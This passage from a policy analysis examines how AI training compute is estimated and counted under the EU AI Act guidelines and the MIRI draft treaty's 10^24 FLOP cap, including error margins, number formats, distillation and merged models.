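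| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates were too high, and the geometric mean of the ratios of estimated to actual compute was 1.4. With so few tests, four of them on the Llama family, this is only weak evidence of a general bias toward overestimation.

A better reason to expect overestimates for newer models is that the curve describes how much compute the reference models needed. If a developer has since found better algorithms or data, the method attributes the resulting gains to extra compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the pace cited earlier, a curve fitted to models a year older would overestimate compute by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.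 It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because the model came out later than the others and its true compute would probably be lower than the curve suggests.

An inefficient run can cause the opposite error, because a model that performs poorly for its training compute appears to have used less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Such underperformance may explain why the benchmark-based estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is so far below the hardware-based one.

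Estimating training compute from benchmark scores does not work for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training a model to reason this way lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. It concludes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, so an analyst who used their scores to rank the two by compute would probably get the order wrong. Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models.

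### Reinforcement learning

The compute used in the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models is harder to estimate from outside than pre-training compute. Companies don't release most of the answers that a model writes during this training, and outsiders can't infer how much of this text there was from the finished model or its price.

The best public reference is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI reports an estimate by Erdil of about 2 trillion generated tokens and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, almost a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. That is eight operations per active parameter per token, two for generating the text and six for training on it. A reference model of the same size would add two operations and raise the count to 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If DeepSeek had trained on only a quarter of the generated text and used no reference model, the count would be 2.6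 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate can therefore vary by almost a factor of three even when the number of generated tokens is fixed.

Chip time doesn't help much, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. To write one token, a chip has to read the parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The geometric midpoints of the two reinforcement learning ranges, 10% and 3.2%, differ by a factor of about three, even though both ranges come from the same analysis by specialists.

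TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a news summary and not a strong source, reports that xAI spent equal compute on pre-training and reinforcement learning for Grok 4. If that means equal operations, the total is twice the pre-training compute. If it means equal chip time, each phase used half of the 246 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation for pre-training and 3% to 10% for reinforcement learning, the total would then be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

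For the first reasoning models, uncertainty about reasoning training hardly affected the estimate of total training compute. Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training for OpenAI's o-series took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base models. This thirtyfold range puts the total between 1.01 and 1.3 times the base model's compute. Developers then scaled up reasoning training quickly. The Decoder reports, without absolute numbers, that OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1. If a later model used ten times as much reasoning compute as Epoch AI assumed, the total would be between 1.1 and 4 times the base model's compute. An outsider who knew the pre-training compute exactly could still overestimate or underestimate the total by a factor of two.

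### How often anyone can check

Developers rarely publish their compute counts after outsiders have estimated them, so most of the available checks only compare one estimate with another.

Inflection AI said that its model Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10^25 for the previous version, which did worse on benchmarks, so Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 for the new one as well. If that figure is right, the 40% claim implies 2.5 × 10^25 for GPT-4, about 19% more than Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures for GPT-4 are close, but they may not be independent, because Inflection was also an outsider and may have relied on the same rumours as Epoch AI.

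The compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be checked against the model's training cost. Epoch AI inferred 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from its benchmark scores, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. That cost is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but also with any other estimate between about 1 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Extrapolating from earlier models has been less accurate. Each generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, the trend overestimated GPT-5's compute by a factor of at least four based on the hardware count for GPT-4.5, or at least sixteen based on the benchmark figure.

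### Past models as reference points for a cap

The drafters of a cap need outside estimates of training compute. To judge how much compute is dangerous, they have to look at what existing models can do and how much compute was used to train them, and many of the most capable models are closed. A regulator checking a declared run would have little use for satellite images or benchmark curves, because it can demand the chip logs, the architecture and the number of tokens.

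An undercount is the dangerous error when a regulator counts a new run, because it lets a forbidden model through. But when drafters use a past model as a reference point for the cap, the danger is an overcount, which leads them to think the model's capabilities require more compute than they do and to set the cap too high. Benchmark estimates tend to overcount the compute used to train recent, efficient models.

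Suppose the drafters decide that danger could begin at GPT-4.5's level of training compute and set the cap 100 times lower. The cap would be 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP based on Epoch AI's listed figure, or 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP based on the hardware count. Nvidia's four-bit test run with 12 billion parameters, which used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, would be illegal under the first cap and legal under the second, even if everyone agreed on that run's exact compute.

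Averaging over several reference models would reduce random error, but not a bias that affects them all. Few of the errors here would cancel between the reference and the regulated run, because the reference estimate comes from outside guesses and the regulated run's count comes from the developer's records. Developers presumably still have the records for their past models, so a treaty could require them to submit counts for those models, under the same rules as for new runs, before the parties agree on the cap. This would reduce the uncertainty for a model like GPT-4.5 from up to 0.6 orders of magnitude to something closer to the 0.15 typical of disclosed runs.

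## The EU AI Act: a 30% error margin and a disputed list of what counts

Developers who count from their own records still need to know how accurate the count must be and which computation to include. The EU's AI Act gives little help with either. Its 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, describes this as the computation used across all activities meant to make the model more capable before deployment.

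The working rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

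The Commission doesn't seem to have revised the guidelines since July 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. These dates are probably mistakes, because the criterion it describes is the one from 2025. According to the National Law Review, the July 2026 amendment of the AI Act did not change the timetable for the duties for general-purpose models.

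There is more pressure to change the threshold itself. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they think the current level covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

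### What 30% allows

A developer may use any method to estimate its compute, provided that the result is, in its best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". If R is the reported figure and T the true one, this means

0.7 × R ≤ T ≤ 1.3 × R

A developer whose run took 10^25 FLOP therefore meets the standard if it reports anything from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission takes the percentage of the reported figure, not the true one, so a report can be too low by a factor of 1.3 (0.11 orders of magnitude) or too high by a factor of 1.43 (0.15). A developer that forgot to subtract full recomputation, and so overcounted by a third, would still be within the margin.

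The Commission also wants the figure in a notification to have two significant digits, and gives 2.3 × 10^25 as an example. With a 30% error, the true amount could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second digit means very little.

The error margin favours developers whose estimates fall just below the threshold. Developers have to estimate their cumulative compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they only have to keep monitoring their compute, even when the upper end of the error range is above the threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be such a case, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula, with a range from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25.

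The EU can tolerate a 30% error margin because the threshold isn't its only test. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and a developer above 10^25 can argue that its model poses no such risk. A cap has no second test to catch a run that exceeds the limit but is reported as under it. To get the same protection from the count alone, a regulator would have to reject any reported count above the cap divided by 1.3, which is 7.7 × 10^23 for a cap of 10^24.

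The 30% margin seems realistic for pre-training. Every version of the architecture count was within 15% of the simplest one for Llama 3.1 405B, and within 26% for DeepSeek-V3. But the hardware and architecture methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in the 23 pairs that Epoch AI compared, so a developer's two estimates will often lie outside each other's margins. Suppose the architecture count is 8.0 × 10^24 and the hardware count is 1.1 × 10^25. A developer free to choose its method can use the lower count and skip the notification. It has to document its assumptions and the uncertainty, but the Commission doesn't ask for a second estimate.

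The same 30% margin applies before and after training, which is generous. The Commission justifies it partly by the difficulty of estimating compute for an unfinished run, but most of that difficulty is gone once the run ends and the developer knows the exact number of tokens and chip hours. A cap could reasonably have a wide margin for the planned run and a narrower one for the completed run.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two of the state laws on the most advanced models, do not appear to state an error margin. Read literally, SB 53 puts a developer under the threshold at exactly 10^26 operations and over it with one more, although nobody can count operations anywhere near that precisely.

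### What goes into the total

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For the 10^25 threshold, developers should as a general rule count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. For a lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, they count only computation that contributed directly to updating the model's parameters.

The Commission gives examples of what counts under the wider definition, because it considers a complete list impossible when training methods change so fast. Erben and colleagues reached different conclusions on several points. They count only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training signals specific to the model's current state.

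| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Left out if other models could use the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not count | Left out |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Need not count | Left out, unless the two models train each other |
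| Averaging the parameters of several models | Counts all of them | Counts a shared base once, then each model's additional training |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from trained models | Counts all of them | Counts only the largest |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Left out |

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief was an earlier attempt at such rules, and Erben and colleagues treat it as a consensus among several leading developers. Like the Commission, it excludes discarded versions of a model and recomputation. The Forum intended the count only as one of several triggers for testing a model directly, and small disagreements over the total matter less for that purpose than for a prohibition.

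The Commission says developers "need not count" these items, which leaves the choice to them. Two developers with identical training runs can therefore honestly report different totals, one with the optional items and one without. The 30% margin doesn't cover this difference, because each total may be exactly right under that developer's reading of the rules.

The Commission treats everything a developer adds after the main pre-training run as part of the same model, and expects the developer to monitor the total compute for the model's whole life. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later gets three rounds of reinforcement learning at 10^24 each reaches 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission. Without such a rule, a developer under a cap could exceed it by splitting training into stages.

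### Synthetic data

Developers often have a model write many samples and keep only the best. In the Commission's example, a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the top 10. All 100 count toward training compute, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

If the generating model is as large as the one being trained, each token the developer keeps takes 10 × 2 = 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, or 26 in total. Leaving out the generation would make the count for these tokens 4.3 times too low. Even if they made up only 9% of all training tokens, the omission would be as large as the whole 30% margin.

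Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, with some hesitation because the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They argue that a developer can store such data and use it for other models, much like text written by people, and that auditors can hardly tell whether a dataset contains it. They add that the compute behind a sample depends on how many others the developer rejected. This last argument seems weak for data a developer generates itself, since it can log every sample, but is stronger for data bought from someone else.

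The exemption for public data is harder to defend under a cap. It applies regardless of who published the data or when, so a developer could generate a dataset, put it online and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that synthetic text on the internet may be indistinguishable from other text, which makes sense for a developer who downloads it. Casper and colleagues would presumably object to this exemption, since they would count even multiplications by zero because developers could exploit an exemption.

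AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much compute could go uncounted. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move in these games and only about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result, so the search took 540 times as much compute as the training (2.7 orders of magnitude more). They count the search compute because the games were tailored to the program's current ability and would have been much less useful for training another model. The Commission's rules also count it, because the games are private synthetic data. If the developer published the games, though, the exemption would seem to remove more than 99% of the total.

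No language model is known to have a ratio like that. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training took only about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training, and at that ratio the rule hardly matters. But developers are scaling up this kind of training, and the rule could matter a great deal if reasoning training reaches five times the compute of pre-training.

### Teachers, judges and merged models

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP and the student 5 × 10^24, the student's count is below the EU threshold and leaves out 95% of the compute used to train the two models.

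The gap would be smaller under a cap, because the cap would also apply to the teacher. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a teacher with 9 × 10^23 and a student with another 9 × 10^23, then use the student as the next teacher and repeat the process. Each model would be legal, but the total compute behind the latest one would keep growing. It is unclear how much capability a developer could gain this way, but an accounting margin wouldn't prevent the practice.

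Distillation also takes compute to run the teacher, which processes the training text and supplies next-token probabilities that the student tries to match. Erben and colleagues count this compute. If the teacher instead writes ordinary text for the student to learn from, they treat the text as reusable synthetic data and leave out the compute used to generate it. The Commission doesn't list running the teacher during distillation among its exclusions, so that compute appears to count under its general rule.

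Some of these disputes are negligible in practice. Erben and colleagues work through the preference training of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Other models wrote and graded answers, and Tülu learned to prefer the better answer in each pair. The training itself took six operations per parameter and token, and a reference copy of the model added two:

C = 8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) = 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP

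The model's original training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much, so including or excluding the reference copy would make no noticeable difference to the total.

Combined models are at the other extreme. If ten models of 10^25 FLOP each are joined into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues' rule gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines require counting the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The difference is one order of magnitude, nearly nine times the 0.11 orders of magnitude that the error margin allows for an undercount.

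Erben and colleagues' own count depends on how the developer combines the models. If the developer averages the models' parameters, they add up the training compute and count any shared part once. Ten unrelated models of 10^25 FLOP each count as 10^26. If the ten models instead share a base of 9 × 10^24 and each has 10^24 of separate training, the total is 9 × 10^24 + 10 × 10^24 = 1.9 × 10^25. If the developer keeps the models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one, Erben and colleagues don't add the models' compute together.

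The drafters of a cap would have to choose between these rules before calculating the accounting margin, because the margin can't cover a tenfold difference.

### Model H and the missing factor of ten

The Commission's annex estimates the compute of eight unnamed models to justify the 10^23 threshold. The highest estimate is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Model H, the language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The two counts of its compute are hard to reconcile.

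Model H looks like Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, but this is an inference from its size and the type of chip. If it is that model, with 1.23 billion parameters and about 9 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives

C = 6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure, and would mean that the chips used only 5% of their peak capacity for the model's own training. The mismatch would remain even if the identification were wrong, because Model G in the same annex was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and training a model with exactly 1 billion parameters on that much data would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

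Distillation could explain much of the gap. A teacher needs two operations per parameter for every token it processes, so a teacher with about 33 billion parameters would account for the missing 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP if it processed all 9 trillion tokens. One with 8 billion would add only 1.3 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^23. One with 70 billion would have needed about 1.3 × 10^24, nearly all the chips could do at full speed, so it can't have processed all the text. A medium-sized teacher, or a large one used for part of the data, would be consistent with the gap. The Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation may also be too high. At 30%, the hardware count would be 4.0 × 10^23 and the gap would shrink to a factor of six.

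If a teacher was involved, both counts may be roughly right, because the architecture count covers only the student's computation while the chip hours also include the teacher's. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. The teacher's probabilities determine how the student's parameters change, but the teacher's own passes don't update any parameters. Model H is below the threshold, at 6.6 × 10^22, if a strict reading excludes those passes, and well above it if a looser reading includes them. A developer allowed to choose its counting method could therefore report a figure on either side of the threshold without making an arithmetic error.

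The threshold of 10^23 FLOP would still be a fair description of the group without Model H, since the other seven models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission can also decide whether a model is general-purpose based on what it can do. The choice of reference models made a bigger difference to the threshold. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed 10^22 FLOP in April. By July the Commission had raised this to 10^23, without changing how compute is counted, because it had decided that research models from non-commercial groups were not representative.

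### Two counts, two kinds of average

Erben and colleagues would end the free choice of method and use the average of a hardware count and an architecture count to determine whether a model is over the threshold. Their annex recommends the harmonic mean, but their main text uses the geometric mean. Which mean is used hardly matters when the two estimates are close, but when they are further apart it can determine whether the model is over the threshold. With estimates of 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.2 × 10^24, below it.

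For a cap, either average is a questionable choice. Two estimates that far apart suggest that one of them contains a mistake, and averaging them would carry part of that mistake into the result. It would be safer to use the higher estimate until the developer has explained the gap.

Erben and colleagues want regulators to look more closely when the estimates diverge significantly, but they don't say how large the divergence must be. They would treat a tenfold gap as evidence of rule-breaking. If Model H has been identified correctly, its two counts differ by a factor of 9.8, just short of that threshold.

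They also propose that developers needn't track minor operations in detail as long as these add up to less than 20% of the total. They chose this figure because it is slightly more than the typical distance between the geometric mean and either estimate, which they treat as measurement noise. But noise can go in either direction, while an omission always lowers the count. If developers left these operations out of the total as well, the true compute could be 1.25 times the count. Combined with the Commission's 30%, the undercount could reach 1.3 / 0.8 = 1.6, or 0.21 orders of magnitude, nearly twice what the error margin alone allows. (A regulator could still ask for a particular technique to be counted.)

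A third estimate could come from a model's energy consumption, which the AI Act requires developers to document. Erben and colleagues suggest using it to infer how long the chips ran. This would help to expose missing chip hours, but it wouldn't show what share of those hours went into useful arithmetic, so the regulator would still need a utilisation figure.

All three estimates rely on figures from the developer, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing the estimates can't reliably detect fraud. Records from cloud providers would be more independent, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission may have no legal right to the data. A treaty that included the countries with the most computing power could give inspectors access to these records.

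### Hooker's objection

In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker objected that policies at the time did not specify how to measure compute when developers use low-precision arithmetic or modern architectures. Erben and colleagues reply that the rules can be standardised. They argue that a hardware count gives consistent results for any architecture or number format, and that the architecture count needs only conventions for special cases. They accept that regulators will have to keep updating those conventions, partly to stop developers from gaming them.

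The hardware count is consistent only if the regulator knows which number formats the chips used, so their claim about it goes too far. For a four-bit run, the wrong assumption can change the result by a factor of four or more. The Commission has settled part of the question by counting operations in all formats equally. But it doesn't specify which format to use for the chip's peak performance in its hardware formula, and it explains how to average over different types of chip but not over different formats on the same chip.

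The architecture formula has a similar gap. A footnote in the consultation draft specified that only the parameters active in each forward pass count. The final guidelines define P as the total number of parameters and restrict the formula to some dense models. This is correct, but it gives developers of mixture-of-experts models only the general instruction to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each. A careful developer will still use the active parameters, but one who overlooks the restriction and applies the formula to a model like DeepSeek-V3 will overcount by a factor of 18.

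The Commission could fix these gaps in a few sentences. Hooker's objection is harder to answer for synthetic data and combined models, where people disagree about what the law should measure. Erben et al. and the Commission interpreted the same recital in the same year, yet their totals for the same model can differ by a factor of ten.

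## The MIRI draft treaty: a cap of 10^24 operations and its counting rule

The AI Act attaches duties to large training runs but doesn't forbid them. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt advanced AI development, published a draft treaty that would forbid them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) until the world can do so safely.

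| Training compute | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A report in advance, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition |

Post-training means any training after a model's pre-training, and all further training of models that existed before the treaty. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions, even above 10^24 operations, for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

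### Why 10^24

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose a cautious cap of 10^24 FLOP. This is slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They don't expect a model trained at the cap with the algorithms of that time to be dangerous, but they want a buffer in case algorithms improve.

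The buffer between the cap and DeepSeek-V3 is thin. They cite research finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a pace that would close the gap in one year. By December 2026, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of their comparison, 16 months earlier. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. The head of the technical body could also change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both approved it.

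The post-training limit deals with the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can prevent large modifications. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training would have been illegal under every count given earlier.

Scher and colleagues don't say at what level of compute they think danger begins. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the draft's full safety margin or how much of it is available for counting errors.

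### An estimate with no stated accuracy

Before a run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the government responsible must submit all the training code and data, and "an estimate of the total FLOP to be used". The draft doesn't specify how accurate this estimate must be and has no equivalent of the EU's 30% margin. Its reasons for the cap don't mention counting errors, and it doesn't explicitly require a new count when the run ends. A developer that estimates 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP is under the cap, even if the true figure turns out to be 1.3 × 10^24.

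This would be easy to fix. The draft treaty presents its numbers as best guesses and leaves many details to annexes. The technical body could also change definitions without amending the treaty, unless the US or China vetoed the change.

The draft also gives inspectors the code and data they need for a good count. These show the model's dimensions, the number of tokens and the number format, and inspectors could rerun parts of the work to check the operator's declaration. Judging by the counts for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, an honest error in a declared run is likely to be closer to a factor of 1.3 than a factor of three. Larger errors are more likely when inspectors discover a secret run and have to estimate its compute from the number of chips and how long they ran.

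An overcount in such a case could have serious consequences. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and it permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against the hardware. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, which is very little time to settle a dispute over utilisation or number formats.

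Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent and argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about wording. But a cap can only do this if the parties agree on how to measure what it limits.

### "Whichever is higher"

The draft does have a rule for number formats. A developer must work out two figures, the raw number of operations and the equivalent number of operations in FP16, and report "whichever is higher". If equivalence goes by bits, the count for N operations on numbers with b bits is

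count = N × max(1, b / 16)

| Format | FP16 equivalent of 10^24 operations | Raw number | Count under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 0.25 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| FP8 | 0.5 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| FP32 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |

The rule counts low-precision operations in full and 32-bit operations double, so it tends to overcount. It does not reduce the count for four-bit training, which makes a model only slightly less capable. A developer who trained entirely in FP32 could perform only 5 × 10^23 operations, although the extra precision would hardly improve the model.

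The draft doesn't define "equivalent". A natural reading is that equivalence is based on bits, because the draft uses them to rate chips, but it could also be based on the time a chip needs for an operation or on the operation's effect on the model. The choice makes no difference for formats with 16 bits or fewer, because the FP16 equivalent is no higher than the raw number on any of these readings, so the raw number applies. For FP32, the count could range from slightly more than the raw number, if equivalence is based on effect on the model, to more than double, if it is based on chip time.

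FP32 matters even in lower-precision runs, because chips still do the additions in that format. If those additions count as 32-bit operations, the count for a BF16 run rises by half, which in effect lowers its cap to 6.7 × 10^23 operations. The draft's formula for rating chips avoids this problem by using only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, and the counting rule could do the same.

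Other gaps could matter more. The draft counts operations "done", which suggests that it includes recomputation, and this could raise the total by up to a third. It also includes reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, but doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or merged models. The choice of counting rule for merged models can change the total tenfold.

The limits also apply to each run separately, and the draft treats pre-training and post-training as different runs. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-train it in five rounds of 9 × 10^22 each. The total would be 1.35 × 10^24, but no single run would break a limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds, since each exceeds 10^22. Adding up compute over a model's whole life, as the EU does, would be a simpler safeguard.

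### Sixteen H100s

To catch secret runs, the draft requires monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It measures other chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a bit-weighted rating of 15,824 (989 multiplied by 16 bits).

Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 unmonitored H100s would take to reach each threshold in FP8 at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The chips would perform

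16 × (1,979 × 10^12) × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, the chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The paper concludes that a prohibited run on undeclared chips would be somewhat impractical. It doesn't apply the calculation to the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in 73 days.

FP4 shortens these times because chips with the same rating can do twice as many operations per second in FP4 as in an eight-bit format. Sixteen H100-equivalents have a combined rating of 253,184. Dividing that by eight bits gives 31,648 TFLOP/s, and dividing it by four gives 63,296 TFLOP/s. At 50% utilisation in FP4, the chips would reach 10^24 operations in one year.

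The two definitions of an H100-equivalent also give different counts for newer chips. Nvidia's Rubin counts as four H100s by its FP16 speed, but as almost nine by its bit-weighted rating in FP4. An owner who could choose the FP16 definition could have much more four-bit computing power within the limit.

| Chips at the 16-H100 limit, 50% utilisation | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
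|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in FP8 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| GB200 in FP4 | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |
| GB300 in FP4, rated by FP16 speed | 2.4 days | 24 days | 8 months |
| Rubin in FP4, rated by FP16 speed | 1.7 days | 17 days | 5.5 months |

In practice, training would take longer, because four-bit runs keep some layers in higher precision and 50% utilisation is hard to reach. DeepSeek-V3 reached 17% of the FP8 peak, and at that rate 16 H100s would need almost six years for 10^24 FLOP. Optimistic assumptions about efficiency are still appropriate, because the limit has to constrain even the most efficient developer. A separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per cluster would also cover some groups of newer chips.

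The same assumptions seem to underlie the draft's timetable for finding existing clusters. It sets a deadline of day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, day 10 for those above 1,000, day 100 for those above 100 and two years for the rest. (The treaty text allows only 120 days for all of them.) In FP8 at 50% utilisation, clusters of exactly those sizes would need 1.2 days, 11.7 days, 117 days and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the first three could not quite finish a prohibited run before their deadlines. In FP4, with the same rating, they would finish with about 40% of the time to spare. Even in FP8, a cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents could finish in 1.3 days, well before its day-10 deadline.

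### What a threefold undercount would let through

Scher and colleagues compare the cap with three models. The third, gpt-oss-120B, is a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

| Model | Training compute cited (FLOP) | Undercount needed to pass the cap | In orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | 4 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10^24 | 5 | 0.70 |

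DeepSeek-V3 was chosen as an example of what to prohibit, but a threefold undercount of a run its size would give 10^24 operations, which complies because the draft only prohibits runs that exceed the cap. With the more precise figure of 3.3 × 10^24, the error would have to be slightly larger. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic for a run that mostly used FP4 could cause such an error, since it led to a fourfold undercount in the earlier GB300 example.

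The monitored range makes an undercount less dangerous than it would be under a cap alone, where the count would be the only safeguard. If a run of DeepSeek-V3's size were undercounted threefold, the developer would still need approval. Inspectors would have the code, could ask for copies of the model during training, and could pause the run if its abilities worried them. To escape monitoring as well, the run would have to be counted as less than 10^22 FLOP, an undercount by a factor of 300.

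### The other proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten list strict limits from three other proposals: *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and others, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Monitoring, reporting or licensing from (FLOP) | Extra controls on clusters from (FLOP/s) |
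|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^18 |

The 10^25 figure is less firm than the table suggests. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of an initial ceiling cited in regulatory proposals. They say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny, which makes it more like a reporting threshold than a cap.

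They do ask for a "substantial safety margin", but to allow for imprecise tests of what models can do, not for errors in counting compute. They would use those tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. They hope to measure compute directly instead of estimating it. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that counts its operations and attaches the running total to every intermediate result. Adding up these records, from the random numbers at the start of training to the finished model, would give the total. This would remove the need to guess utilisation, but the hardware needs several more years of development, and someone would still have to decide which operations count.

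Aguirre also relies on better measurement and sets no numerical error margin for the cap. Developers would first provide well-documented, good-faith estimates and later have to provide cryptographically certified totals. A standards body would write detailed counting rules, which Aguirre thinks would leave relatively little ambiguity.

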